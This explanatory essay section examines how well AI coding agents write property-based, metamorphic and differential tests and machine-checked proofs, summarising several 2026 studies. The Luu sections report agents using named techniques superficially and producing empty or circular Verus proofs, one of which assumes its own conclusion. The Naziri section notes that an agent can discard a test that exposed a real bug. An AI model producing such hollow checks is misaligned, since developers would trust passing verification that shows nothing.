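The first line tells Hypothesis to choose whole numbers from 50 to 1,000, and the last line checks that each of those orders ships free. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If it chose them at random, only about one run in ten would include 50. But it tends to try the ends of a range, so it would probably find the bug.

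The property came from the shop's rule. Someone who derived the property from the code instead would write 51 as the lowest value, and the test would pass no matter how many inputs it ran on.

A metamorphic test compares the outputs of related runs. For example, it might check that a larger order never costs more to ship than a smaller one. The faulty function obeys that rule, so it would pass this test despite its bug.

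A differential test compares two programs that should agree, such as the new function and the shop's old checkout page. If they return different fees for an order of 50, one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents write property-based tests. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and gave agents the faulty code along with its documentation, which was the only statement of what the code should do. Every bug broke a documented rule, but the library's own tests still passed.

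The agents found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on the model, when the prompt explained property-based testing. Compared with a more open request for a failing test, the effect of this explanation ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 42. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs with the explanation, but with the open request it stopped after exposing a single bug in a library. Almost all of its gain came from the instructions to use Hypothesis and to test the whole documented specification.

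These rates are far above those in most of the trials with faulty code, but the tasks were more favourable. Jing and colleagues chose bugs that a property could catch, and the open request at least made clear that the library had a bug. The score also counts only the bugs found, so a wrong test doesn't lower it.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unknown bugs in ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the machine-learning library PyTorch. It used Agentic-PBT, a detailed prompt that has a coding agent read the code and documentation, propose properties, write tests and investigate the failures. For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the property being tested. About 41% of the oracles compared the output with that of another run or another program, as metamorphic and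 differential tests do.

The researchers filed 180 bug reports from these tests. Forty-four of the reports described bugs that other people had reported independently after the model's training data ended. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three and hadn't yet answered the rest. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which a check for crashes would have missed.

This is good evidence that models can find real bugs when they take the expected behaviour from documentation. But well-known programs have far better documentation than most company code. Agentic-PBT also lets the agent revise a test when it judges a failure to be a false alarm, so a misjudgement can remove a test that revealed a bug.

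### Telling an agent which technique to use

A developer might simply tell a coding agent to use one of these methods. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu compared 30 conditions, most of which named a testing technique or tool. In each run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program for Zstd, a format for compressed data. According to Luu's earlier description of the task, the agents received the written standard for the format but had no internet access and never saw the tests used for scoring. Each condition had 160 runs, half of them at a higher effort setting.

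No instruction helped much. Agents given no advice on testing wrote a fully correct program more often than those in 21 of the other 29 conditions. The instruction to use property-based testing ranked second. The instruction to use Proptest, a library for such tests, ranked third, but the one to use QuickCheck, another such library, ranked 25th. Differential testing ranked 28th. The joke instruction "Make no mistakes" ranked sixth, which suggests that chance explains much of the ranking, and Luu warns against reading much into it.

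Luu found that the agents mostly wrote their usual tests and used the named technique superficially. Of the 160 runs with QuickCheck, 63 checked only one property. None of the agents told to use differential testing wrote two full programs to compare, and when agents wrote a small part twice, they repeated the same bug. Agents told to write metamorphic tests checked sensible relations, but in parts of the program that rarely went wrong.

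Zstd reads certain bits in reverse order. Agents often got this wrong, and some of their tests couldn't expose the mistake because the test data was the same in both directions. Asking for ordinary unit tests roughly doubled the number of tests at the lower effort setting but didn't make the programs more correct, and some of those tests expected wrong results.

A short guide that Luu had written in a few minutes scored best. In it, Luu asked the agent to think of other ways to read a requirement and then choose a check whose result depends on the reading. For "free shipping over 50", that check would be an order of exactly 50. But agents did not follow much of the guide, and some still tested the reversed bits with data that hid the mistake.

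Luu measured whether the finished programs were correct, not how many bugs the tests caught. Most of the comparison rests on one task and one model, though a second task, with 40 runs per condition, gave similar results. The agents in the studies by Jing and by Naziri had detailed instructions and only had to find bugs in existing code, whereas Luu's agents also had to write the program. That probably explains much of the difference in results, and it means a developer can't count on getting results like Jing's and Naziri's by adding "use property-based testing" to a request.

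### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs. Someone states precisely what the program must do, a person or a model writes a proof that the program does it, and a computer checks every step. If the checking software works, it will catch any mistake a model makes in the proof.

For the shop, a formal specification might set the fee at 0 for every order of 50 or more and 5 for every smaller order. The faulty function returns 5 for an order of 50, so no valid proof could show that it meets this specification. But if a model writes the specification from the code, the specification will set the fee at 0 only for orders above 50. The proof then succeeds and confirms the bug with more apparent authority than any test.

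The value of a proof therefore depends on who wrote the specification and what it was based on. A specification can also be correct but too narrow to rule out a bug. For example, somebody could prove that the faulty version of `shipping_cost` never crashes and never returns a negative fee.

Luu's comparison included several tools for proving or modelling how programs behave, but agents mostly used them on matters that had little to do with their bugs. Those given Verus, a tool that can prove properties of Rust code, proved general statements about the format rather than properties of the program they had written. Some of the proofs were empty. One assumed that three numbers lay within certain limits and concluded that all three did.

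Agents produced a model in 159 of 160 runs with TLA+, a language for modelling how a system behaves, but Luu found no case where a problem in the model led the agent to correct the program. Kani, which checks Rust code directly, led to a fix for one significant bug in 160 runs.

These agents had little guidance, so the results don't show what an expert could achieve with the same tools. They do show that even when a proof passes, a developer still needs to read the statement that was proved. That statement can be much shorter than the program or the proof, and so easier to review, but the reader has to understand the formal language and know the rule the statement should express.

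### False alarms and the need for a decision

Expected results that don't come from the code will sometimes conflict with correct code. When Zhao and colleagues tried their technique on the repaired versions of their Java methods, 39.0% of the tests written from descriptions failed, compared with 37.5% of those written from the code. About half of these failures seem to be tests that didn't compile, which a tool can safely discard. The other half, about 19% of the tests written from descriptions, ran and wrongly reported a problem.

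Most code is correct, so false alarms would far outnumber the failures that reveal bugs. Suppose one method in 20 has a bug and the model writes the same number of tests for each method. At this study's rates, about one in 85 failing tests written from descriptions would reveal a bug, compared with about one in 110 for tests written from the code. Descriptions improve the odds slightly, but few developers would investigate 85 failures to find one bug.

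Sorting the failures first, as Meta did, makes the work more manageable but can't remove all the false alarms. In a trial on 100 Python packages, Agentic-PBT reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers checked 50 of the reports that a model had ranked higher and judged only 28 to be real.

The remedies also use varying amounts of computing time. A description requires one extra request to the model. In Luu's comparison, a long guide to a property-based testing library raised the cost of a run by 26% at the lower effort setting and 41% at the higher one, without making the programs more correct.

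Time from people who know the intended behaviour is harder to get. Maintainers had not yet answered half of the new bug reports that Naziri and colleagues filed. Meta's engineers could answer within minutes, but they had just made the change in question and only had to say whether one difference was expected. A good tool can reduce the work to a question like that, as TiCoder does when it asks programmers to approve a test.

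Someone still has to know what the code is supposed to do. If the shop's developer isn't sure whether an order of exactly 50 ships free, neither a better test nor a proof will settle it. The person who does know may work in marketing and never see the code.
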